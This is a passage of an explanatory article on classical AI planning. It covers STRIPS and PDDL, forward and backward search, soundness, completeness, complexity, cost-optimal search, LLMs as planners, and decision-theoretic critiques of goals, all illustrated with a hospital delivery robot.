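# Classical planning as goal satisfaction, and planning that ranks histories by value

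## Plans, goals and histories

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planning program receives a description of the present situation and the actions available to an agent, then works out which actions the agent should take and in what order. In classical planning, the foundational form, the program also receives a goal, and any sequence of actions that ends with the goal achieved is correct. Other planners compare the whole courses of events that different sequences would produce, and return a sequence whose course of events ranks best by some set of values.

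*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital robot that carries blood between storage areas and sometimes to surgeries. A person is standing in its way. The robot can ask the person to move and then wait, or it can sound a loud air-horn. Either way, the person moves and the blood arrives. A *goal planner* returns any plan whose final state satisfies the stated goal, so if the goal is to reach the destination, it may return either plan. A *value planner* ranks the two courses of events by the values they satisfy and returns a plan that no other ranks above, which here might well be asking. If the horn were the only way through and the ranking put a quiet corridor above a delivery, the value planner would return a plan that leaves the blood undelivered, which a goal planner could not do because that plan doesn't satisfy the goal.

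### States and actions

A *state* is a complete description of which facts hold at one moment. It is usually written as a list of the true facts, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible states, and n of them give 2ⁿ. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) uses the example of a house with three facts: the person is inside or outside, the door is locked or open, and the person either has the keys or doesn't.

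An *action* has preconditions and effects. The preconditions are the facts that must hold before the agent can take the action at all. The effects come as two lists, one of facts that the action makes true (the add list) and one of facts that it makes false (the delete list). Unlocking the door, for example, requires a locked door and a key in hand, and it deletes the fact "locked". If the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*, the next state is

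s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

The state after an action consists of everything true before it, plus the facts the action adds, minus the facts it deletes. Facts that the action neither adds nor deletes stay as they were.

A lookup table of all states and transitions would do the same job for the house, but not for a freight network. Aiello and Georgievski give an example with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Loading a container onto a truck at some location is just one kind of action, but it has 45 million possible instances. So the person who describes the domain writes one general rule for loading, and the program fills in the particular truck, container and location.

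### Where the model came from

The add and delete lists go back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson designed for Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described the design in a technical note, *STRIPS*, before the program was finished. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) presented it in a paper, *STRIPS*, at a conference in London that September.

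Nilsson and Fikes needed a way to state what an action leaves unchanged. An earlier system by Cordell Green had treated planning as theorem proving, and it needed special axioms for everything an action did not affect, such as one stating that objects keep their positions when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the facts that an action changes and assumed that the rest carry over. More than twenty years later, in *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), they still thought this was arguably the main technical contribution of the work. They also called their treatment of the problem "vague and flawed" and credited Lifschitz with a satisfactory formal account.

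Planners today mostly use a simpler representation than the original, which stored states as arbitrary formulas of first-order logic. The standard language for writing planning problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Its manual, *PDDL* (1998), accompanied that year's planning competition, and according to the textbook chapter *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, the language has not changed since 2008. It is still widely used. For example, *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) builds on its STRIPS fragment. A PDDL problem has a domain part, which describes the actions, and a problem part, which gives the objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain description of the hospital can therefore be reused for any number of deliveries, with a new goal each time.

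### Plans, histories and the assumptions behind them

A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions for the agent to carry out from a given initial state. Applying the actions one after another produces a new state at each step, and the last of these is the *final state*. The *history* of the plan is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish:

s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, aₙ, sₙ

Other writers call roughly the same thing a "chronicle" (Haddawy and Hanks 1998, *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*) or a "trajectory" of states (Aiello and Georgievski).

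It is not obvious that a plan should have just one history. In ordinary life it doesn't: the same intentions, carried out on two different mornings, lead to two different days. The classical model secures a single history by assumption. Haddawy and Hanks give the assumptions as follows:

- The planner knows the initial state with certainty.
- Actions are deterministic, which means that an action taken in a given state always has the same result.
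- Nothing changes except through the agent's own actions.

All of these are necessary. If the planner were unsure whether the corridor was clear, the same plan would have one history for each possibility. If the person sometimes ignored a polite request, the history would fork after it. And if a second person could wander into the corridor, the state might change between two actions. In *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, the slides for the textbook chapter of the same name, Nau (2025) adds further simplifications: the number of states is finite, no two actions happen at once, and the model has no explicit clock.

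When a plan has exactly one history, a planner can treat the two as interchangeable. It can compare two plans from the same initial state by comparing their histories, and it can evaluate a plan by running the model forward and inspecting the result. The agent does not need to observe its surroundings while it acts. Blythe (1999), in *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty*, describes a classical plan as a sequence that the agent executes "blind", with no branches for what it might discover on the way.

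Real environments mostly break these assumptions, as Fikes and Nilsson, who built STRIPS, found early on. When Shakey carried out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the planner's prediction, so they added an execution monitor, a second program that checked after each step whether the rest of the plan could still work. Nau considers prediction errors tolerable if they are infrequent and do not have severe consequences. That seems a fair defence of the model for a robot moving boxes, but a weaker one for a robot near an operating theatre. The hospital example still keeps to the classical assumptions.

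### The robot in the corridor

Grandi and colleagues describe the robot's world with six facts:

- *blocked*: a person is in the robot's way.
- *theatre*: the robot is near the operating theatre.
- *destination*: the robot has reached its destination.
- *delayed*: the robot has spent time asking and waiting.
- *annoyed*: the robot has annoyed someone with the horn.
- *dangerous*: the robot has done something dangerous.

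The last three exist to keep track of what the robot has done. Six facts make 64 possible states, most of which never come up. The robot has four actions, with these effects:

| Action | Effect | When the effect occurs |
|---|---|---|
| ask | *delayed* becomes true | always |
| ask | *blocked* becomes false | if *blocked* is true |
| horn | *annoyed* becomes true | always |
| horn | *blocked* becomes false | if *blocked* is true |
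| horn | *dangerous* becomes true | if *theatre* is true |
| move | *destination* becomes true | if *blocked* is false |
| skip | none | – |

Grandi and colleagues depart slightly from STRIPS by attaching conditions to an action's effects instead of to the action itself. In STRIPS, *move* would have "not blocked" as a precondition, so a blocked robot could not take the action. In their version, a blocked robot can take it, but nothing happens. Every sequence of actions is therefore a legitimate plan, including useless ones such as (move, move), which leaves the robot where it began. This approach also means that *horn* annoys someone even if nobody is in the way.

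Now put the robot in front of the person, away from the operating theatre, so that *blocked* is the only true fact. Two plans will get it through, (ask, move) and (horn, move). Running the table forward gives their histories, with each state written as the set of facts true in it:

| Moment | (ask, move) | (horn, move) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | {blocked} | {blocked} |
| After the first action | {delayed} | {annoyed} |
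| After *move* | {delayed, destination} | {annoyed, destination} |

Asking and sounding the horn both remove the obstacle, but asking takes time and the horn annoys someone. Either way, *blocked* is false by the time the robot moves, so *move* has its effect and *destination* becomes true.

Near the operating theatre, the initial state is {blocked, theatre}, and both plans still get the robot to its destination. The plan (ask, move) ends in {theatre, delayed, destination}. The horn now also triggers its conditional effect, so (horn, move) ends in {theatre, annoyed, dangerous, destination}.

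### Goals and rankings

A *goal* is a condition that picks out a set of goal states, and a plan solves the problem if its final state belongs to that set. In Aiello and Georgievski's house, the goal is to be outside with the keys. Two of the eight states satisfy it, one with the door locked and one with it open, so a plan that ends in either is a solution. This was the most common definition of a planning problem in Haddawy and Hanks's survey of three planning conferences of the 1990s. Of the 67 papers that reported a planning algorithm and defined success clearly enough to classify, 55 used it.

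The robot's goal is *destination*, so {delayed, destination} and {annoyed, destination} are both goal states. The two plans satisfy the goal equally, since a final state cannot be more or less of a goal state. They differ in what happened along the way.

One final state contains *delayed* and the other *annoyed*, but they differ only because nothing in the model makes these facts false again. If the person calmed down and the robot made up the lost time during the drive, both plans would end in {destination}, and no condition on the final state could distinguish them. A condition on the history still could, such as one requiring that no one is annoyed at any point.

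The number of successful plans also grows quickly with plan length. Of the 16 plans with exactly two actions, only the two in the table reach the destination from the blocked corridor. Of the 64 plans with three actions, 18 do. One of these is (ask, horn, move), in which the robot asks the person to move, waits until the way is clear, and then needlessly sounds its horn at them. Judged only by the goal, this plan is as good as any other that reaches the destination.

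A familiar way to choose among solutions in classical planning is to count their actions or add up the actions' costs. Nau calls a solution with the fewest actions "shortest" and one with the lowest total cost "optimal". Counting actions would rule out the robot's unnecessary use of the horn, but it would not distinguish (ask, move) from (horn, move), which have two actions each. Comparing costs would distinguish them only if someone had already decided what a delay or an annoyed person costs.

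A *ranking* allows for that decision. It is an order over histories in which, for any two, one is better, they are equally good, or, in some rankings, they are incomparable. Each plan has a single history, so the order also ranks plans. A plan is *non-dominated* if no other available plan is better. Several plans may be non-dominated, just as several may achieve a goal.

Most rankings that matter for planning take a list of *values*, which are conditions that it is good for a history to satisfy, and combine them in one of two ways. A *weighted ranking* gives each value a number and adds up the numbers of the values that a history satisfies, so many small values can outweigh a large one. A *lexicographic ranking* compares two histories on the most important level of values and moves to the next level only to break a tie.

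Weighted and lexicographic rankings can disagree about which history is better. Suppose one history satisfies a single value worth 5, and another satisfies two lesser values worth 3 each. The weighted ranking prefers the second history, by 6 to 5. A lexicographic ranking with the 5-point value alone on the top level prefers the first, however many lesser values the second satisfies. Grandi and colleagues rank the robot's plans lexicographically.

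## How a classical planner finds a plan, and what it guarantees

The blocked robot has four actions available at each step, so it has over a million plans of exactly ten actions. Those plans pass through only seven states in total. Classical planners therefore mostly search through states instead of plans, and they record how they reached each state.

### Searching forward

The plainest method is breadth-first search. It keeps a queue of states that it has reached but not yet looked beyond, and works as follows:

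1. Test the initial state against the goal. If it passes, return the empty plan. If not, mark it as seen and put it in the queue.
2. If the queue is empty, report that no plan exists.
3. Take the state at the front of the queue and *expand* it: apply every available action to it, one at a time, and compute the state that results.
4. If the resulting state already has a "seen" mark, discard it.
5. Otherwise, test it against the goal. At the first success, stop and return the actions that led there. If the test fails, mark the state as seen and put it at the back of the queue.
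6. After the last action, go back to step 2.

Put the robot in front of the person again, away from the operating theatre, with *destination* as the goal. Suppose the domain file lists the actions in the order *ask*, *horn*, *move*, *skip*. The search expands two states before it stops:

| State expanded | *ask* | *horn* | *move* | *skip* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {blocked} | {delayed}, new | {annoyed}, new | {blocked}, seen | {blocked}, seen |
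| {delayed} | {delayed}, seen | {delayed, annoyed}, new | {delayed, destination}, goal | not tried |

The search returns (ask, move). If we swap the first two actions in the file, {annoyed} enters the queue before {delayed}, so the search expands it first and returns (horn, move). The order of the actions in the file therefore determines whether the person in the corridor gets a polite request or hears the horn, even next to the operating theatre, where sounding the horn is dangerous.

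Breadth-first search at least returns a plan with as few actions as possible, because it reaches every state one action away before any state two actions away, and so on. Depth-first search doesn't guarantee this, because it follows each new state onwards before trying the remaining actions. With the actions in their original order, it goes from {blocked} to {delayed}, then to {delayed, annoyed}, then to the destination. It returns (ask, horn, move), which uses the horn unnecessarily.

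### Guidance from the goal

A planner can search in every direction when a problem has seven states, but not when it has as many as a freight network. For larger problems, it needs to use the goal to decide which direction to search.

One option is to search backwards. The planner starts from the goal *G*, a set of facts, and asks which action could come last. A candidate must add at least one fact in *G* and delete none of them. Before that action, the following condition must hold:

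G′ = (G \ add(a)) ∪ pre(a)

*G′* is everything in *G* that the action doesn't supply, plus the action's preconditions. The planner treats *G′* as a new goal and repeats the step until it reaches a condition that the initial state satisfies.

For the robot, it helps to replace "not blocked" with a positive fact, *clear*, which *move* requires and which *ask* and *horn* both add. Only *move* adds *destination*, so the condition before *move* is {clear}. *Ask* and *horn* have no preconditions, so the condition before either one is the empty set, which every state satisfies. The planner returns whichever plan it completes first, *ask* then *move* or *horn* then *move*. It never tries *skip*, which adds nothing, and it never checks *annoyed* or *dangerous*, because neither fact appears in the goal or in any precondition.

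Most modern planners search forwards with a *heuristic*, a function that estimates the cost of reaching the goal from a given state. The search expands the most promising state first instead of the oldest. A planner can compute these estimates for any domain by solving an easier version of the problem, called a *relaxed problem*. A common relaxation drops the delete lists, so facts stay true once they become true. A robot that drives from the blood store to the ward is then in both places and doesn't need to drive back.

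The heuristic h_add uses this relaxation. It gives each fact *p* a cost, measured from the current state *s*:

- cost(p) = 0 if *p* is true in *s*.
- Otherwise, cost(p) = the smallest value of 1 + Σ cost(q) over all actions that add *p*, where *q* runs through the action's preconditions.

The estimate for *s* is the sum of the costs of the goal facts. In the blocked corridor, *clear* costs 1 and *destination* costs 2, so the estimate is 2. It stays at 2 after *skip* and falls to 1 after either *ask* or *horn*. The heuristic therefore steers the search away from doing nothing, but it doesn't distinguish between asking and sounding the horn.

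The sum can be too high. If the robot had two deliveries to make beyond the same person, h_add would count two actions for each, four in total, although the robot needs to clear the way only once and could finish in three. h_add is still a good guide to plan length. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) compared several ways of predicting the length of the shortest plan, using problems small enough for breadth-first search to solve. Across three domains, the average rank correlation was 0.931 for h_add, 0.802 for a count of the goal facts that were not yet true, and 0.400 for a neural model they had built for the purpose.

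Some planners use the goal before the search begins. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that first removes all effects and actions that cannot influence the goal. In the hospital example, that step would remove *delayed*, *annoyed* and *dangerous* from the model, and *ask* and *horn* would then differ only in name. For a goal planner, this saves time and does no harm, because it doesn't change which plans are solutions.

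### The guarantees and their proofs

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns achieves the goal. Breadth-first search is sound because it records each state with a sequence of actions that leads to it from the initial state, and returns that sequence only if the state passes the goal test.

A planner is *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, and each enters the queue at most once, so the search must end. Suppose a plan exists and passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₖ, where sₖ satisfies the goal. The search starts from s₀ and expands every state in the queue unless it finds a plan first. When it expands a state on this list, it adds the next one to the queue unless it has already seen it. So if it hasn't already found another plan, it eventually reaches sₖ, tests it and succeeds.

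By the same argument, a negative answer can be trusted, because the queue runs empty only after the search has tested every state the agent can reach. If the robot had no voice or horn, the search would expand {blocked}, find that *move* and *skip* both lead back to it, and correctly report that there is no plan.

A heuristic changes the order in which the search expands states, which leaves these guarantees intact as long as the search eventually gets to all of them. If a heuristic also discards states as *dead ends*, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, the guarantees depend on those states really being dead ends. In Spanner, a standard test domain, a worker walks down a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners on the way to tighten nuts, and each spanner works only once. If the worker walks past too many spanners, there won't be enough to tighten all the nuts. Pereira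 and colleagues' planner detects this by comparing the number of loose nuts with the number of usable spanners that the worker is carrying or can still reach. The heuristic h_add can miss it because a used spanner remains usable in the relaxed problem. The search is still correct in that case, but it may spend time exploring states that can't lead to the goal before it tries others.

There is also a limit on how long a plan ever needs to be. A plan with k actions passes through k + 1 states. If k is 2ⁿ or more, there aren't enough different states to go round, so some state occurs twice. Cut out everything between the two occurrences. The remaining actions still work, since their results depend only on the current state, and they lead to the same final state. Repeat this until no state occurs twice, and at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions remain. (The cuts preserve the final state but not the history,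 which is enough for a goal planner.)

For the robot's six facts, the limit is 63 actions, far above the two it needs, but some problems reach the limit. In one such problem, the n facts are the digits of a binary number. Each action switches on one digit and switches off all the lower digits, and it can be used only when the lower digits are all on. With three facts, counting from 000 to 111 takes seven actions, and with 30 facts the shortest plan has more than a billion.

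Finally, anyone can check a proposed plan without knowing where it came from. The checker starts from the initial state, confirms that each action's preconditions hold before applying its effects, and tests whether the last state satisfies the goal. This takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the plan, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of them. Grandi and colleagues prove this for their version of the model, in which effects have conditions. Planning researchers usually check plans with a program called VAL.

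### How hard planning can be

Finding a plan can be hard, even though checking one is easy. Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means that the decision problem is in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. It is also at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, in the sense that each of them can be translated into it in polynomial time.

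Breadth-first search may have to store all 2ⁿ states, but planning still belongs to the class because a much slower method needs very little memory. To find out whether state *t* is within 2ⁿ steps of state *s*, the method tries every state *m* as a halfway point and checks whether *m* is within 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps of *s* and *t* is within 2ⁿ⁻¹ steps of *m*. It splits each of these checks in the same way, and after n halvings only single steps remain. At any moment it stores only about n halfway points, and it can reuse that memory for the next attempt. The method relies on the limit on plan length, which determines how far it needs to search.

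The other half of the proof turns computations into planning problems. For any program that runs in a limited amount of memory, facts can represent the contents of the memory, actions can carry out the program's instructions, and the goal can be that the program has answered yes. A plan exists exactly when the program answers yes, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE.

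Hardly anyone expects such a method to exist, although nobody has proved that it doesn't. Every known complete planner takes exponential time on some problems. Checking plans quickly doesn't help much, because a plan may be exponentially long. But Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, and many problems with thousands of facts are easy to solve.

### Limits of the guarantees

All of these proofs apply only to the model. If the person in the corridor ignores the robot's request, the plan (ask, move) fails in the hospital, even though it is still a correct answer to the planning problem.

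Errors in the problem file have the same effect. Pereira and colleagues' planner checks each new task against the assumptions the planner relies on. This check exposed a mistake in a training task about robots painting floor tiles, from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest between planning programs. The task's initial state placed one robot on a tile but also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could drive onto it. A sound planner could have returned a plan that put two robots on one tile, and the plan would have been correct according to the file. The organisers have since fixed the task.

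The guarantees also apply only to the goal as written. Soundness concerns whether the final state satisfies that formula, not side effects or plan cost, so (horn, move) beside the operating theatre and (ask, horn, move) are both sound answers. The algorithms are working as intended here, and if the theatre should be kept quiet, the problem has to include that requirement.

A complete planner is guaranteed to give an answer eventually, but in practice it can run out of time or memory first. If a planner stops after half an hour without finding a plan, it has not shown that no plan exists.

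### Cost-optimal planning

We can specify more of what matters by assigning a cost to each action. In *cost-optimal planning*, the planner must return a plan with the lowest total cost among those that achieve the goal.

The standard method is A* search, which Nils Nilsson, one of the designers of STRIPS, published with Peter Hart and Bertram Raphael in 1968. For each state in the queue, A* adds the lowest known cost of reaching it to the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost, then expands the state with the lowest total. It tests a state against the goal only when it removes the state from the queue, because it may find a lower-cost path before then.

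A* returns a lowest-cost plan if no action has a negative cost and the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates. Suppose A* were about to return a plan of cost C when a plan of lower cost C\* exists. Then some state on the lower-cost plan is still in the queue, and A* has already found a lowest-cost path to it. Since the heuristic doesn't overestimate, the total for that state is at most C\*, which is less than C, so A* would have expanded that state first.

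Pereira and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write admissible heuristics for particular domains. In Miconic, a lift takes passengers to their floors. The Miconic heuristic counts two actions for each waiting passenger (boarding and leaving), one for each passenger already aboard, and one for each floor, other than the current one, that the lift still has to visit. Suppose the lift is at floor 1, one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3, and another wants to go from floor 3 to floor 2. The estimate is 4 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan takes 7 actions, because the lift has to stop at one of the floors twice.

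Such a heuristic never overestimates if it is zero in every goal state and no action lowers it by more than the action's own cost. Over the course of any plan, the estimate must fall to zero in steps no larger than the action costs, so it cannot have started above their sum. GPT-5.6 Sol proved both properties for each heuristic, and the proof checker Lean verified the proofs. The resulting planner solved 281 of 900 competition tasks optimally, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. Lean's verification covers the optimality of the plans but not any report that a task has no solution.

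*Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (Speck, 2022) shows that even a perfect heuristic can make search exponentially slower for a planner that processes large sets of states at once.

In the corridor example, if *move* costs 1, *ask* 3 and *horn* 10, the plan (ask, move) costs 4 and (horn, move) costs 11. A cost-optimal planner therefore chooses (ask, move), whatever the order of the actions in the file. If *horn* costs 1 instead, it chooses (horn, move). Standard classical planning gives an action the same cost in every state. If using the horn should cost more near the operating theatre, the modeller needs either two versions of the action or one of the extensions that Speck examines, in which costs depend on the state.

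Now suppose the robot cannot ask. It can get through only by using the horn, so the planner returns (horn, move) whether the horn costs 10 or 10 million. Standing still might cost nothing, but it leaves the blood undelivered, so the planner doesn't weigh it against (horn, move). As Speck puts it, classical planning treats the goal as "a hard constraint". The planner uses costs only to rank the plans that satisfy the goal, so it won't give up the goal to avoid a high cost.

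### Language models as planners

A large language model can also produce a plan when given a PDDL file in its prompt. Until recently this worked badly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025; since updated with newer models) found that it now works about as well as the best classical planners on a demanding set of tasks.

Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition. Each model had one attempt at each task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. In a second round, they replaced all the names in the files with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

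| System | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the tasks and the best classical planner 65%. With one attempt per task, a lead of 11 tasks is weak evidence that Gemini plans better, and the results differ greatly between domains. Gemini solved all 45 Spanner tasks, where no classical planner solved more than 38, but only 16 of the Rovers tasks, where LAMA solved 34. The language models also used far more computing power. Still, the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 is clear, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

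When a sound classical planner fails on a task, it has run out of time or memory, and it returns no plan. A language model, however, may return a plan that doesn't work, because the way it generates text doesn't ensure that the next action's preconditions hold. It may also fail to find a plan when one exists. Corrêa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model on its own is therefore neither sound nor complete.

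Recognising unsolvable tasks is a further difficulty, which a count of solved tasks doesn't measure. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) included ten unsolvable tasks among fifty, such as a delivery to a city whose only truck had been removed. The models recognised that there was no plan in 32 of 360 attempts. These were older models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they read the tasks in plain English, so the figure may be much too low for current systems. But even if a model got all ten right, its answers would be judgements, whereas a classical planner that exhausts its queue has proved that no plan exists.

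Soundness is easy to restore by running every plan through a validator such as VAL and discarding those that fail. The remaining plans all achieve the goal in the planning model. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed building systems in which a language model suggests plans and external critics check them. According to *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), the critics make such a system sound, but its completeness depends on whether the language model can generate all the relevant candidates.

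A validator can only reject plans, so it can't supply one that the model never produces. As *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) points out, even a generator of random strings may eventually produce the right plan, but the chance at each attempt is too small to be useful. And no number of rejected plans would show that the task has no solution.

Completeness must be proved for the method that produces the plans. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), Stein, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a program that solves every task in a domain, along with a proof that Lean could check. In the Spanner domain, one strategy that works is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and use a different one for each nut. The researchers obtained a program and a valid proof for 12 of 13 domains. Each proof covers tasks of any size that meet a written list of constraints.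 These constraints must guarantee that a plan exists, so the program, unlike breadth-first search, does not need to recognise unsolvable tasks.

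## What a goal says about preferences, and what it leaves out

A goal such as *destination* has three uses in a planner, according to Haddawy and Hanks. It gives a short definition of success. It narrows the search, since a planner that works backwards from *destination* never has to consider *skip*. It also sets a horizon, because nothing that happens after the robot arrives can affect whether the plan succeeds.

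People usually give a planner a goal because they want it achieved, but they want other things too. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has a way to describe everything they want at once. A *utility function* U gives each history a number, with larger numbers for preferred histories. If a plan could lead to several histories, its *expected utility* is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability:

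EU(plan) = Σ P(history | plan) × U(history)

Under decision theory, an agent should choose the plan with the highest expected utility. A goal planner facing the same uncertainty would choose the plan most likely to achieve the goal. These choices can differ, and a goal can express exactly those preferences for which they always agree.

### When a goal is enough

Suppose, contrary to the classical assumptions, that people in the corridor move for a polite request only 95% of the time and for the horn 97% of the time. A polite delivery is worth 10, a delivery with the horn 6, and no delivery 0. Asking has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, and using the horn has 0.97 × 6 = 5.82. Asking is therefore a much better plan, even though the horn is more likely to achieve the goal.

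Haddawy and Hanks state the general result, which they first proved in 1990. Ranking plans by their probability of achieving the goal agrees with ranking them by expected utility, for all plans, only if utility is a step function. Every history that achieves the goal must have the same utility, H, and every history that doesn't must have the same lower utility, L.

If utility is a step function, with value H when the goal is met and a lower value L when it isn't, a plan that succeeds with probability p has expected utility L + p(H − L). This rises with p, so the plan most likely to succeed also has the highest expected utility.

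To see that nothing else will do, take two successful histories g and g′, where g has the higher utility, and a failed history f. Plan A leads to g with probability p and otherwise to f. Plan B leads to g′ with the slightly higher probability p + ε and otherwise to f. The difference between them is

EU(A) − EU(B) = p(U(g) − U(g′)) − ε(U(g′) − U(f))

The first term is positive and doesn't depend on ε, while the second approaches zero as ε does. So for a small enough ε, plan B is more likely to succeed but has lower expected utility. The same construction works for two failed histories of unequal utility, if the plan that is slightly more likely to succeed leads to the worse one when it fails. All successes must therefore have the same utility, and so must all failures.

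The plan more likely to achieve the goal is guaranteed to be the better one, for all pairs of plans, only if utility is a step function. If a robot has just two plans, the likelier one might also be the better one even when utility is not a step function.

If utility is nearly a step function, the goal may still be a fair guide. If successes are worth between 9 and 10 and failures between 0 and 1, a plan that succeeds with probability p is worth at least 9p, and a plan that succeeds with probability q is worth at most 10q + (1 − q) = 9q + 1. The first plan is sure to be better if p exceeds q by more than one ninth. Haddawy and Hanks used similar bounds in earlier work. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, object that when an agent has several goals, the other things it cares about can vary enough to push utility outside any fixed bounds.

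### The hungry monkey

Under the classical assumptions, a plan's probability of success is either 0 or 1. Success is always the better choice only if every history that achieves the goal is better than every history that doesn't. This condition is weaker than requiring a step function, but it is still strong.

Wellman and Doyle use the example of a hungry monkey trying to get bananas, which is standard in AI planning. Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, had already used it to show how a utility function could guide a planner. Outcomes in which the monkey has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are, how good they are, and whether the monkey slipped on a peel or wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, so a monkey that considers only whether it gets bananas may choose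 badly by its own preferences. We could not fault that choice if the goal were the only standard.

Adding a second goal makes the problem worse. In *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives*, Doyle and Wellman (1994) consider someone who wants high pay and short hours. Suppose every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours. By the first rule, a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and by the second, the reverse is true. The two jobs must therefore be equally good, whatever the person thinks about the trade-off.

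*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves that the same thing happens with any number of independent goals. Outcomes are ranked only by whether they achieve all of the goals, some of them or none, so achieving nine goals out of ten ranks no higher than achieving one.

### Preferring a goal, all else equal

Wellman and Doyle address this by comparing only outcomes that are otherwise alike. A condition is a goal if, whenever two outcomes differ only in whether the condition holds, the outcome where it holds is at least as good. It is a *strict* goal if that outcome is also better in at least one such comparison. Having bananas is a strict goal for the monkey because it would rather have them than not, whether it wins or loses the lottery. This doesn't tell us whether the monkey would rather have bananas and lose the lottery or win the lottery and have no bananas.

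This reading allows an agent to have many goals at once, but it leaves many pairs of histories unranked. One history is sure to be at least as good as another only if it achieves every goal that the other achieves and matches it in everything the goals don't cover. Suppose the robot's goals are to deliver the blood, to avoid delay and to annoy nobody. The plan (ask, move) causes a delay and (horn, move) annoys somebody, but each achieves the other two goals, so the goals don't rank them. Three goals give eight combinations of success and failure, which form 28 pairs, and the all-else-equal rule ranks 19 of them. With ten goals, it ranks only about one pair in nine.

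Wellman and Doyle also warn that achieving a goal need not raise expected utility. Goals are good with all else held equal, but actions rarely hold all else equal. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, and sounding the horn next to the operating theatre has a one-in-four chance of causing an accident that lowers utility by 50. If the blood can't be delivered without sounding the horn there, delivering it has an expected utility of 10 − 12.5 = −2.5, while standing still has 0. Delivery isn't worth pursuing in that situation, but it is still a goal, because a delivery with no accident is better than neither a delivery nor an accident.

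### The raincoat

Whether a condition is a goal can also depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Wellman and Doyle imagine a person who would rather be out of the rain than in it. In the rain this person prefers to wear a raincoat, and out of the rain prefers not to. These preferences rank four outcomes:

| Outcome, best first | Coat on? | Coat on, out of the rain? | Coat off, out of the rain? |
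|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the rain, no coat | no | no | yes |
| Out of the rain, coat | yes | yes | no |
| In the rain, coat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain, no coat | no | no | no |

The natural description uses two facts, whether the coat is on and whether the person is in the rain. On that description, staying out of the rain is a goal. Neither wearing the coat nor going without it is a goal, because wearing it makes things better in the rain and worse out of it.

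We can instead describe the outcomes by the three columns on the right, which still distinguish all four. But the two outcomes out of the rain differ in all three columns, so we can no longer change the coat there and hold the rest equal. That leaves only the comparison between the two outcomes in the rain, where the person prefers wearing the coat. Wearing the coat is now a goal, although the person's preferences haven't changed. If the last two columns were about being in the rain instead of out of it, going without the coat would become a goal.

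Some goals don't have this weakness. Wellman and Doyle show that if a condition is a goal under a description in which every combination of facts is possible, it remains a goal under every other description. Staying out of the rain is one such goal. For the goal of wearing a coat, they suggest looking for a deeper goal, such as being dry, or making the goal conditional, such as wearing a coat when in the rain.

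The writer of a planning problem chooses which facts the model contains and which combinations of them can occur. A condition may look like a goal only because the model leaves out the situations in which achieving it would do harm.

### Parts of a compound goal

Planners often split a compound goal such as "p and q" into the subgoals p and q and work on them separately. But the subgoals need not be things that anyone wants.

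Doyle and colleagues give an abstract ranking of four outcomes that shows this, and a hospital can supply the content. Let p be "the blood is out of storage and at the theatre" and q be "the operation has begun". A plausible ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. Both are true, and the operation goes ahead with blood at hand.
2. Neither is true, and the hospital can try again tomorrow.
3. Only p is true, and the blood goes to waste.
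4. Only q is true, and the patient is on the table without blood.

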